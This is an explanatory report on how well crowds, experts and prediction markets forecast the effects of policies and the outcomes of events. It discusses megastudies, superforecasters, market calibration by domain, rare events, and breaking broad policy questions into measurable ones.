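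An experiment in Sweden tested ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. An offer of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by just over 4 percentage points. Information about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness raised it by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Before the results were public, 52 experts forecast both effects, and 55 per cent of them predicted a larger effect for the payment.

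To see how well a crowd of ten would have done, Otis used a method called bootstrapping:

1. Draw ten experts at random from the 52, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that the same person can appear twice.
2. Average their forecasts for the payment, and separately for the information.
3. Count the crowd as correct if the average for the payment is higher.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and calculate how often the crowd is correct.

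In the results Otis presented, crowds of ten bootstrapped from a panel of 52 experts were correct 95 per cent of the time, and crowds of thirty almost always. Bootstrapping doesn't produce this improvement automatically. Larger crowds converge on the whole panel's view, so they would have been wrong more often if the experts' average had favoured information. Bootstrapping also can't show whether a different panel would have reached the same view.

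A vote would have worked much less well than an average. If eleven people each have an independent 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 63 per cent of the time. An average also reflects how large a difference each person expects. If three experts expect information to win by one point and two expect the payment to win by five, most expect information to win, but the average forecast puts the payment ahead by 1.4 points. Something like this probably happened in Sweden.

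Otis compared 161 pairs of policies from the seven experiments. Individual experts identified the better policy 65 per cent of the time, crowds of ten about 83 per cent and crowds of thirty 86 per cent. Increasing the crowd from one expert to ten therefore added 18 percentage points, while increasing it from ten to thirty added only about three. For pairs whose measured effects differed more clearly (p < 0.10), crowds of ten were right 88 per cent of the time and crowds of thirty 92 per cent.

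These are good results, but they rest on less evidence than 161 pairs might suggest. An experiment with ten policies yields 45 pairs, and a panel that badly overrates one policy can get up to nine of them wrong. Otis did not adjust for this overlap, but gave each experiment equal weight. Individual accuracy also varied a lot. Experts did quite well when they compared psychotherapy with cash in Kenya, but were close to guessing when they compared messages about masks in the United States. Averaging predictions helped in all seven experiments.

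### Do experts beat students and online workers?

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, compared how well several kinds of forecaster predicted the results of one experiment. In the experiment, nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys to score points. They were split among 18 versions of the task, with about 550 people in each. Some versions offered different rates of pay, and others used psychological motives, such as comparison with other participants. Forecasters saw the results for three rates of pay and predicted the average score in the other 15 versions.

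DellaVigna and Pope contacted 314 academic experts, of whom 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It missed the actual scores by 5 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent for an individual expert, and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individuals. This crowd did much better than the crowds of economists in Reia and Fontanari's study, largely because DellaVigna and Pope judged accuracy over 15 questions together. Most experts beat the average on several single questions, but hardly any did so across all 15. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts greatly improved accuracy.

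| Forecasters | Number | Individual error in predicted scores | Rank correlation, individuals | Rank correlation, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 8% | About 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | Somewhat larger | About 0.4 | About 0.8 |
| MBA students | 160 | Larger | About 0.4 | About 0.8 |
| Online workers | 762 | Much larger | About 0.4 | 0.95 |

The online workers were poor at predicting scores but ranked the versions as well as the experts did. Many of them misjudged how hard people would work in general, which made all their forecasts too high or all too low. This kind of error does not affect the ranking. Their group's 0.95 does not prove that they were better than the experts at ranking, since there were only 15 versions.

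Expertise made little difference among the academics. Full professors and highly cited researchers were, if anything, less accurate than their colleagues, and PhD students in economics were at least as good as the experts. The experts had expected the opposite. Accuracy on one simple question about pay was a better guide to accuracy on the rest. Non-experts whose answer to it was 100 points closer to the truth were about 30 points closer on the other questions, compared with 9 points for experts. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope selected a fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who were individually 15 per cent more accurate than the experts. An analyst without track records could do something similar by including a few past experiments in the questionnaire.

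Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the economists' forecasts with those of a cruder method. He drew straight lines between the three results the economists had seen, and assumed that people respond only to the pay they expect. This method ignored all the psychology that the experiment was about, yet it was about as accurate as an individual economist. The economists' average forecast would probably have beaten it, because the average was more accurate than nearly all of the individual forecasters.

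### Academics and practitioners make different mistakes

The public did worse in a test closer to real policy. *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) reports 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people about an experiment with 32,059 Americans. The experiment tested 25 ways to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence, which gave forecasters 75 possible effects to predict. Academics and practitioners, who work on the problem directly, both outperformed members of the public.

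Practitioners identified more of the interventions that worked (higher sensitivity), while academics identified more of those that did not (higher specificity). Practitioners were therefore better at predicting which interventions would do best, and academics at predicting which would do worst.

Which group to ask depends on how bad it is to miss a real effect compared with testing one that isn't real. Suppose 20 of the 75 effects are real. Practitioners pick out 16 of them but also 25 that are not real, while academics pick out 12 and only 10 that are not. Testing everything on the practitioners' list would take 41 tests, compared with 22 for the academics' list. The 19 extra tests would find four more real effects. That is worthwhile if a test means sending some emails, but perhaps not if it means running a training programme for a year.

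### What economists and the public expected in Germany

In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and 1,024 members of the German public to forecast the results of a survey experiment. In the experiment, Germans said whether public spending on schools should increase. One group received no information, another learned that the government spent €7,300 per pupil each year, and a third could click a link to find out. The table shows the percentage in favour of more spending.

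| | No information | Told the figure | Could look it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 77 | 59 | 72 |
| Economists' forecast | 65 | 49 | 53 |
| Public's forecast | 47 | 41 | 40 |
| Public's forecast after seeing an earlier result | 53 | 46 | 45 |

The first column shows the level of support, and the differences between columns show the treatment effects. The economists underestimated support by 12 points. They were much closer on the effect of telling people the figure, predicting a fall of 16 points when support fell by 18. They predicted a fall of 12 points for the link, but support fell by only 5, and fewer than a quarter of people clicked. They still ranked the two effects correctly. The public underestimated support by 30 points and ranked the effects in the wrong order, expecting falls of only 6 points for the figure and 7 for the link.

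The last row comes from another 1,019 people, who learned before forecasting that 78 per cent had favoured more spending in a similar survey in 2019. This anchor raised the average forecast for the first group from 47 to 53, still 25 points below the figure they had read. It did little to improve forecasts of the effects, which were now falls of 7 and 8 points. Offering a euro for a correct answer helped less than the anchor, and taking part in the experiment beforehand hardly helped at all. A larger lay crowd would not have come closer either, because the forecasters shared the same error.

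How people reasoned made more difference. Members of the public who said they had used knowledge or deduction forecast 57 per cent support in the first group, compared with 44 per cent for those who relied on gut feeling. The economists' field made almost no difference, as in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

### Expecting too much

Forecasters who rank measures well can still be far too optimistic about all of them. In two comparisons by Bowen, always predicting no effect was more accurate than behavioural scientists' forecasts. The first used a trial of 53 programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. The 90 practitioners who made forecasts expected an average of 2.5 extra visits a week, but the real average was about one extra visit every six weeks. In the second, 237 behavioural scientists forecast the results of trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that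 test small changes to things like letters and forms. The forecasters expected the average trial to raise the share of people doing what the unit wanted by 4.98 percentage points, but the real increase was 1.61.

Bowen scored individuals, but averaging their predictions might have made them more accurate. A crowd's mean squared error can't be lower than the square of its average bias. The table uses Bowen's figures to compare this minimum with the error from always predicting zero.

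| | Average individual's squared error | Lowest possible for the crowd | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 6.02 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| Nudge-unit trials | 54.59 | 11.4 | 7.48 |

Averaging could have removed most of the error in the nudge-unit forecasts, but even the average of an unlimited crowd would probably have been less accurate than always predicting no effect, though the margins of error for those trials are wide. Averaging could have removed little of the error in the gym forecasts, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Experience was of limited help, as scientists who had run more than five nudge trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 points on average.

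One reason may be that people asked about a programme focus on the programme itself. Bowen points out that gym attendance also depends on work, mood, the weather and much else, which forecasters may not consider.

Forecasters can remain too optimistic about a measure even when there is evidence that it has already failed. In the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, politicians recorded telephone messages for their constituents, some with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. Researchers tested whether the calls improved people's opinions of the politicians and the government, and found no such effect in a pilot or in the full experiment. A group of 280 academics and research staff predicted the results of the full experiment, and their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

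News of the failed pilot made no significant difference to these forecasts. But it led forecasters who were unfamiliar with this kind of research to lower their predictions of how many people would answer the politician's question by 16 percentage points, while those who considered themselves familiar with it did not change theirs. An analyst who recruits only specialists in a measure may therefore get the people least willing to accept evidence that it doesn't work.

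### Free rides and text messages

Some trials, often called megastudies, test many measures at once on the same population. They are a demanding test of forecasters because the measures are often alike. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight sets of text messages on 3.66 million customers of an American pharmacy chain. All eight reminded people to get a COVID-19 booster, and one also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy. The researchers asked 199 lay people and 163 behavioural scientists to forecast the results. The table shows the increase in vaccination within 30 days, in percentage points.

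| | Lay forecast | Expert forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder with free rides | 20.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Reminders only, average | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Lay people and experts both expected free rides to do best, but the rides came seventh out of eight. The correlation between forecasts and results was −0.01 for lay people and 0.24 for experts. These correlations are a weak test of skill at ranking, because the best and worst messages differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The forecasts for free rides are stronger evidence of failure, because both groups predicted a substantial advantage that did not exist. This error matters for policy: the White House had arranged a similar scheme with Uber and Lyft in 2021, and nobody evaluated whether it worked.

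Milkman and colleagues suggest that forecasters overlooked how few people were getting the booster. Only about 5 per cent of those who received no message got it within 30 days. Earlier reminders had raised vaccination rates by up to 4 percentage points, but in places where many more people were getting vaccinated anyway.

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that impartial judges failed to predict which of the gym trial's 53 programmes would be most effective. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, considers it premature to conclude that forecasters can't rank programmes. Each judge saw only three programmes, which meant few could compare similar ones, and each programme had forecasts from only 17 lay people, nine public health academics and five practitioners. The trial results themselves distinguished even the best programme from fewer than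 half of the others.

A flu vaccination trial at Walmart avoided some of these problems, since forecasters predicted the results of all 22 messages. Collins reports a correlation of 0.6 between lay people's forecasts and the results, but no correlation for the scientists who had designed the messages. Neither group predicted the best message. The sources disagree about how large an effect the scientists expected. Bowen reports that they predicted more than twice the real effect, while Collins says they underestimated it by about a quarter. Bowen's figure is an average from only 24 people and has a very wide margin of error, so a few extreme answers may explain the difference.

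Sometimes policies differ so little in their effects that there is almost no ranking to predict. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people to forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes to masks and willingness to wear them. The messages had no clear effect on either party, which the forecasters did not foresee. Across 56 possible effects, the correlation between the average forecasts and the results was −0.03. The same people were much better at predicting attitudes and behaviour without the messages, with a correlation of 0.82.

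### When is the order right?

When a crowd compares two measures, any error that affects both forecasts equally cancels out. What matters is the error in the predicted difference, which is partly individual and partly shared. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the chance that a crowd of n people picks the better measure is:

Φ(d / √(t² + s²/n))

d is the true difference between the two effects, s is the typical size of the individual errors, and t is the typical size of the shared errors. Φ converts the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 per cent and 1 becomes 84 per cent.

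If all of Otis's pairs were equally difficult, his results for one expert and for thirty would imply that s is about 2.5 times d and t about 0.8 times d. By the formula, ten experts would then be right 81 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent he found, and an unlimited crowd 89 per cent of the time. If the errors were the same but the true difference were a quarter as large, thirty experts would be right 61 per cent of the time. Crowds should therefore be more useful for comparing measures whose effects are likely to differ widely, such as a payment and a leaflet, than for comparing two leaflets.

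Free rides are an example of a large shared error about one measure. The idea appealed to almost everyone, so a larger crowd would only have been more likely to choose it.

### Choosing what to test

An analyst who only has to decide which measures to test needs only a rough ranking. For the Walmart trial, researchers submitted more than 30 designs and the organisers had room for nine. The organisers chose partly on their own forecasts of impact, according to *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022). A crowd of about ten outsiders could help with that choice at little cost, and if it overestimated every design by a similar amount, the shortlist would be the same. The trial would then show which of the crowd's favourites did not work. However, a good design that the crowd had rejected would go untested, so it makes sense to fill a few places by lottery, a method that Duckworth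 and Milkman mention for choosing among submissions.

The predicted effect sizes are not safe to use for planning the trial, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A team that planned around the 4.98 points forecast for the nudge-unit trials, when the true effect was 1.61, would recruit only about a tenth of the people it needed. It could easily miss a real effect and conclude that the measure had failed.

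The size of the effects also matters when policies differ in cost. In the example of the three letters, the crowd expected the weakest to raise vaccination by 5 points and the strongest by 8, when the real effects were 1 and 4. If the weakest cost €1 per person and the strongest €2, the crowd's forecasts would imply 5 points per euro for the weakest and 4 for the strongest, but the real figures would be 1 and 2. An analyst using the forecasts to compare value for money would therefore choose the wrong letter, even though the crowd had ranked the letters' effects correctly.

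Scaling the forecasts down would help, but there is no standard correction. The forecasts were about three times too high in the nudge-unit trials and about fifteen times too high at the gym. The best guide is a measured result from a similar trial in a similar population. Forecasters should see it before they answer, though the German anchor shows that they may give it too little weight.

Otis also suggests using crowds to choose policies when experiments are impossible. Help would be most valuable there, but forecasts can be checked against experiments only for measures that researchers can randomise. Most of the measures in these studies were messages, payments or training that produced results fairly soon. Someone forecasting the effect of a reminder can draw on dozens of earlier trials of reminders, but the Dutch experts had no trials of abandoned lowlands to learn from.

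## How well do crowds forecast the events that policy depends on?

Crowds forecast political and economic events fairly well when the outcome is weeks or months away, and crowds chosen for their track records do better than others. Their advantage over specialists is smaller than popular accounts suggest. Policy often depends on events that are rare, unprecedented or many years off, and there is much less evidence about how well crowds forecast those.

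### The intelligence tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a forecasting tournament that ran until 2015. Researchers from five universities competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions about world affairs. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, about 1,600 preselected people took part in the first two years. Each had to forecast at least 25 questions and update those forecasts while the questions were open. The team that won both years, later known as the Good Judgment Project, combined training with a record of each person's skill.

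Each year the project put its superforecasters, the most accurate 2 per cent, into teams of their own. Some people reach that group by luck. If a thousand equally skilled people forecast the same questions, the best 20 would look impressive, but they would probably be average the next year. The superforecasters instead became more accurate. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on the project concluded that skill explained at least part of their success, though practice and better teammates probably helped too.

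Atanasov and colleagues found that superforecasters had a 21 per cent advantage over ordinary crowds, measured by Brier score. Converted back into probabilities, the scores show that with the full algorithm, the ordinary teams did as well as someone who always puts 68 per cent on the answer that turns out to be right, and the superforecasters did as well as someone who always puts 72 per cent on it. That four-point difference is a real gain over a hundred questions, but it would seldom change a decision about a single question.

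### Did superforecasters beat the intelligence analysts?

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters without access to secrets beat professional intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. The figure became public through a leak to a *Washington Post* columnist. The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced the claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices in an internal prediction market for analysts.

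The study's winning forecasts came from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. The study had no group made up only of superforecasters, though Arb's reviewers at first thought it did. They corrected this after a reader objected and a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, confirmed the error. How well the forecasts did against the analysts' also depended on how the researchers combined them.

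| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Best algorithm | 30 to 35 per cent better |

The best algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 1, while the analysts' market did neither. Goldstein and colleagues chose that algorithm after seeing the results, but this probably mattered little, since they reported that several of the project's other methods came within 2 per cent of it. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the US think tank IFP by the two people who run Arb, put the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

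The analysts also may not have been forecasting in their own fields. They chose which questions to answer, and one reader of Arb's review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. The study is therefore better evidence about two ways of combining forecasts than about how amateurs compare with experts.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers who want to know whether good forecasters beat specialists should hold everything else equal:

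- Both groups answer identical questions, and the questions fall within the specialists' own field.
- Both forecast on the same dates and can update equally often. A forecast made a week before an election has an unfair advantage over one made in the spring.
- The groups are of similar size, and the researchers combine their answers by the same rule, chosen before the results are in.
- Both have the same reason to be accurate. An official whose department funded a project may not feel free to give it a 20 per cent chance.

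Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, Hypermind, a prediction market company, worked with Johns Hopkins University on 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters were 3 per cent more accurate than the experts, and people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues. If so, the 3 per cent understates the forecasters' advantage over experts in general. Leech and Yagudin, who wrote the IFP article, suspect an advantage of 10 per cent or more over experts without training in probabilities, but this is an informed guess from a handful of studies.

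There is a good argument for consulting forecasters even where the best specialists are more accurate. A ministry can look up a forecaster's record but usually can't tell which specialist is most accurate, because reputation is a poor guide. In practice, it is therefore choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert.

Secret information can outweigh forecasting skill. US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable" in early December 2021 and later as "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public website that scores people's probability forecasts, did not put the chance above 50 per cent until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave Russian troops only a 15 per cent chance of entering Kyiv. One of the earliest warnings about COVID-19, however, came from an anonymous Metaculus user while many public health experts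 were playing down the risk. Neither case shows which group is better, but a ministry with good intelligence of its own would be unwise to replace it with a public forecast.

### A million forecasts

The largest test of public forecasts appeared in PNAS in October 2026. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four co-authors, who had released an earlier version as *The knowability of the future*, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Some of these platforms use real money, others play money or points. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve domains, including elections, geopolitics, technology and security, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead.

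Gilead and colleagues found that crowd forecasts were well calibrated overall, across platforms and in many domains. Tabarrok (2026) praises this result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

An early price can be well calibrated and still tell a ministry little, because calibration is only part of accuracy. In the earlier example of ten rivers, Ben and Carla were equally well calibrated, but only Carla could tell some of the rivers apart. The million forecasts show a similar difference over time. According to the news site NEWSru.co.il, they were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, before most of the relevant information had appeared. Accuracy improved later mainly because people got better at telling what would happen from what would not.

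The biases mentioned earlier affect some of the areas that matter most to governments. Forecasts were too high for conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. An official who treats the prices of war contracts as probabilities will, on average, expect too many wars. Gilead discussed one possible cause, the effect of emotion on forecasts about security, in an interview with the newspaper Globes (2026).

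The journal abstract is also more cautious than the first version, which ended by suggesting that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The journal abstract adds that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events.

Two elections soon showed why that caution was needed. Polymarket's prices gave Bolsonaro a high chance of winning in Brazil, but Lula won. Padova (2026) reported in Globes that three days later Polymarket's favourite in Israel, Eisenkot, led throughout election day, but partial results then favoured Netanyahu. These misses don't refute the study, because a calibrated market's 70 per cent favourites should lose three times in ten. But the market's average record would have done little to help a government that had prepared only for the favourite.

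### What does 70 cents mean?

The size of the bias in different areas is clearer in Le (2026), *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, an analysis of 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each domain and each length of time before the outcome, Le fitted this equation:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is zero and b is 1, the price is the right probability. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 per cent, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table converts Le's values of b for Kalshi into the chance that a 70-cent contract will pay out, assuming a is zero.

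| Domain | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance and economics | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Politics, which includes both elections and government policy, stands out because its prices are too close to 50 cents. A week before the outcome, a political contract priced at 70 cents is worth about 83 cents, and one priced at 30 cents is worth only about 17. Le found the same tendency on Polymarket, where the average b of 1.45 implies that a 70-cent contract would pay out 77 per cent of the time. A method that doesn't assume this equation gave similar results for Kalshi, where contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89 per cent of the time in politics and 69 per cent in weather.

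These figures are more useful as a warning than as a correction table, because roughly half of the raw variation in b is estimation noise and a is not always zero. Le's b measures whether prices are too close to 50% on either side, whereas Gilead and colleagues found that forecasts of election events were too low on average. An analyst who raised every political probability would make the prices for outsiders less accurate.

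Long-range prices may stay too close to 50 cents partly because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract on an unlikely event five years away trades at 5 cents. Someone sure that the event won't happen can buy the other side for 95 cents and collect a dollar in five years, a return of about 1 per cent a year. Unless the platform pays interest, a savings account may well pay more, so traders have little reason to push the price down. This can't explain why prices on political events are still too close to 50 cents in the last week of trading.

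Because results differ between domains, an overall result can mislead. In Le's data, politics accounts for only 3 per cent of Kalshi's contracts, while sport and cryptocurrency account for 63 per cent, so political prices could be badly wrong without much effect on the exchange's overall calibration.

### Rare events with large consequences

The same problem is worse for events that hardly ever happen. Suppose a crowd gives a 2 per cent chance to each of 1,100 events. That is correct for 1,000 routine events, but the other 100 are wars and banking crises with a real chance of 10 per cent each. About 20 of the routine events and ten of the disasters will happen, or 2.7 per cent of the total, so the crowd would look almost perfect on a calibration chart.

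A government could lose a lot of money by putting the chance of a crisis at 2 per cent when the right figure is 10 per cent. Suppose the crisis would cost €1 billion and a €50 million precaution would prevent it. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is €20 million, so the precaution is a waste of money. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is €100 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. On average, this error adds only 0.0064 to the Brier score, the same as forecasting 42 per cent when the right figure is 50 per cent.

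More data may not reveal that a crowd has misjudged the risk of a rare event. If a crowd puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic flood at one in a thousand and the truth is one in a hundred, there is still a 37 per cent chance that a century will pass without a flood. Forecasting records are much shorter than that. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (2026) covers twelve years of trading and 1,141 markets. About 800 of these (70 per cent) concern elections and geopolitics, and only a few can have been about any one kind of disaster.

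Markets are also awkward for measuring small probabilities. Kalshi's lowest price is one cent, so its prices can't represent a chance of one in a thousand. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 because tiny price changes there distort the estimates. That is statistically sensible, but it means the results don't cover the range in which most forecasts of catastrophe would fall.

For a rare event, an analyst needs to know how often similar events have happened, what would have to go wrong first, and whether the forecasters have dealt with anything like it before. A crowd can help assess the individual steps that would lead to the event, but its record on elections and interest rates doesn't guarantee that it can forecast the event itself.

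### When nearly everyone expected too little

Recent forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) show that most of a large and varied group can make the same mistake. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

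Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was already $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI systems would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

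Because the forecasters shared this error, adding more superforecasters or including the public would not have helped, but giving more weight to AI experts would have. This fits Arb's tentative suggestion in 2022 that expertise might help more in a complex field like machine learning than in the world affairs on which superforecasters had built their reputation.

Superforecasters may have been misled by their habit of expecting little change. That is a good starting point for most questions about borders, treaties and governments, and it would have improved the market prices that overstated the risk of war, but it works badly for something that is growing fast. The company leaders' better record does not reflect judgement alone, since they could see their own sales and unreleased systems.

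The missed forecasts about AI are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Revenue, test scores and the speed of research all rise when AI improves faster than expected, so dozens of wrong answers may reflect one big surprise. The misses do show that it is risky to correct forecasts by category. Gilead and colleagues found that forecasts about technology were too high on average, but an analyst who had therefore lowered every forecast about AI would have made a serious error larger.

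### How far ahead, and about what?

Crowds have a strong record of forecasting recurring events with clear results days or weeks ahead. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. The superforecasters' Brier score, averaged by meeting, was 0.102, and Polymarket's was 0.126 (lower is better). Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, and 25 meetings is a small sample, especially since the four banks often react to the same news. The 1,756 daily forecasts he also reports don't add much, because forecasts of the same meeting on successive days share an outcome. Polymarket's prices, which are free to view, would often be good enough for a finance ministry.

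Court rulings also suit crowd forecasting because they are regular and have plenty of precedents. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) uses an open online contest in which 7,284 people predicted 425 US Supreme Court cases. The best way of selecting and combining participants got 80.8 per cent of the cases right. The court overturns the lower court's decision about 70 per cent of the time, so always predicting a reversal would also have done fairly well. The 80.8 per cent is also the best result from more than 275,000 ways of building a crowd, so it is probably a little too high. Keeping good forecasters was harder than finding them, since only six people took part in all six terms.

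Crowd forecasts are less reliable when traders lack the necessary knowledge. Online markets now take bets on subjects from climate change to quantum computing, but researchers question their accuracy, as Ahart (2026) reports in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The market price of a bet on a laboratory result may reflect little more than news coverage.

How well crowds forecast events about a year ahead depends heavily on the subject. Results from the intelligence tournament support using selected forecasters for political questions with a definite deadline, though much of the evidence comes from the last few months before an outcome. Diebold and colleagues found that averaging economists' year-ahead growth forecasts removes only about a sixth of the squared error. Nearly everyone underestimated how far an accelerating trend would go in 18 months.

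There is little record of how accurate forecasts are beyond a few years. For its report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the large American grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more. It learned little, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. It is also hard to choose questions that are neither too hard nor too easy. *Long range subjective probability* gives an example of each: nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead, while anyone could have guessed that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build nuclear weapons.

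The more promising long-range questions between those extremes concern things that change slowly, such as borders, the spread of nuclear weapons or countries' rankings on corruption. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a change will happen by a certain date without having to say when. An analyst could ask for the chance of a change within five, ten and 25 years, then score the five-year forecasts while there is still time to revise a policy that depends on the longer ones.

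## How can a forecast be made to bear on a policy choice?

A forecast helps a government choose a policy if at least one possible answer would change the decision. Ministers tend to ask broad questions, but analysts can score forecasts only on narrow ones, so someone has to break the broad question into measurable parts. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a policy can give the wrong idea of the policy's effect.

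### The minister's question

A minister might ask what to do about rising tension with China, while an analyst might ask forecasters whether trade between the US and China will exceed $500 billion next year. The analyst's question has a date, a threshold and an official source that will settle it, but it leaves out what the minister could do. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) quote Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Peter Scoblic, who warn that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". Writing good narrow questions is also a skill, and the next section describes Czech officials' experience with it.

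Occasionally a forecast nearly settles the choice. In the earlier example, a €50 million precaution would prevent a crisis costing €1 billion, so it is worth buying if the chance of a crisis is above 5 per cent. A minister who writes down that threshold beforehand knows which forecasts would change the decision. But this holds only if the precaution works. For most measures, the minister also needs to know how much difference they would make, and a forecast of the crisis doesn't include that.

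### Breaking up a question about China

Foretell was a crowd forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Page and colleagues used it to ask how technology and security policy might look in 2025. They began with three scenarios. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", US–China tension rises while the AI industry booms. In "Virtually Integrated", tension falls and the industry booms. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension rises and a shrinking industry relies more on defence money. Each scenario would call for different policies on matters such as export controls and immigration.

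They then worked from the scenarios down to numbers:

1. List the trends that would lead to each scenario, such as rising tension.
2. Choose measurable signs of each trend, such as trade and visas.
3. Project each sign forward from past data, and ask the crowd for its own forecast.
4. Subtract the projection from the crowd's forecast, and divide by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval.
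5. Average the results for each trend.

The fourth step measures how surprising the crowd's forecast is, given the past. For 2021, past data pointed to US–China trade of about $647 billion, with an interval $156 billion wide. The crowd, mostly graduate students in relevant fields, expected $505 billion. Dividing the $142 billion gap by the width of the interval gives 0.9.

| Sign of rising tension | Departure from trend |
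|---|---|
| Less US–China trade | 0.9 |
| Fewer visas for highly skilled Chinese applicants | 1.1 |
| More unfavourable public opinion of China | 0.5 |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 |

Page and colleagues concluded that the forecasts favoured the two scenarios in which tension rises. However, the largest departure in their data, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, and growth in remote work was a sign of the "Virtually Integrated" scenario. Averaging all the trends for each scenario, and counting those that point the wrong way as negative, would give 0.86 for "Virtually Integrated", 0.33 for "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and −0.86 for "Domestic & Securitized". Page and colleagues sensibly declined to average the trends this way, because with so few signs it would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them. They therefore chose between the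 scenarios by judgement.

On the first 16 such questions to resolve, the crowd was more accurate than the projections, according to CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*. But some questions stayed open into the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

### Finding out what people disagree about

CSET later used Foretell to study the future of relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. The team interviewed and surveyed 17 stakeholders and divided them into optimists, who expected relations to improve over five years, and pessimists, who did not. Both groups and a crowd of nearly 400 people forecast measurable things that might affect or reflect those relations. The crowd made more than 2,700 forecasts.

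The optimists and the pessimists differed by a statistically significant amount on three questions. The pessimists expected more Americans to have low confidence in the military, and the largest technology companies to have less revenue and a lower total value of defence contracts. The crowd agreed with the pessimists on all three. CSET likens the crowd to a reliable third party who can settle a dispute, but the crowd's agreement with one side doesn't prove that side right. Because CSET compared only 17 people on more than three questions, some of the differences could also have arisen by chance.

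The most useful finding was a disagreement that no crowd forecast could settle. Nearly half the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve relations with the Defense Department, and none of the pessimists did. An official considering support for the sector for that reason needs to know whether strengthening it would improve relations, which a revenue forecast can't show.

Breaking up a question therefore has two drawbacks. The measurable signs only approximate what the minister cares about, since trade with China can fall because of a recession or a pandemic as well as tension. The forecasts also describe where things are heading without showing what any action would change.

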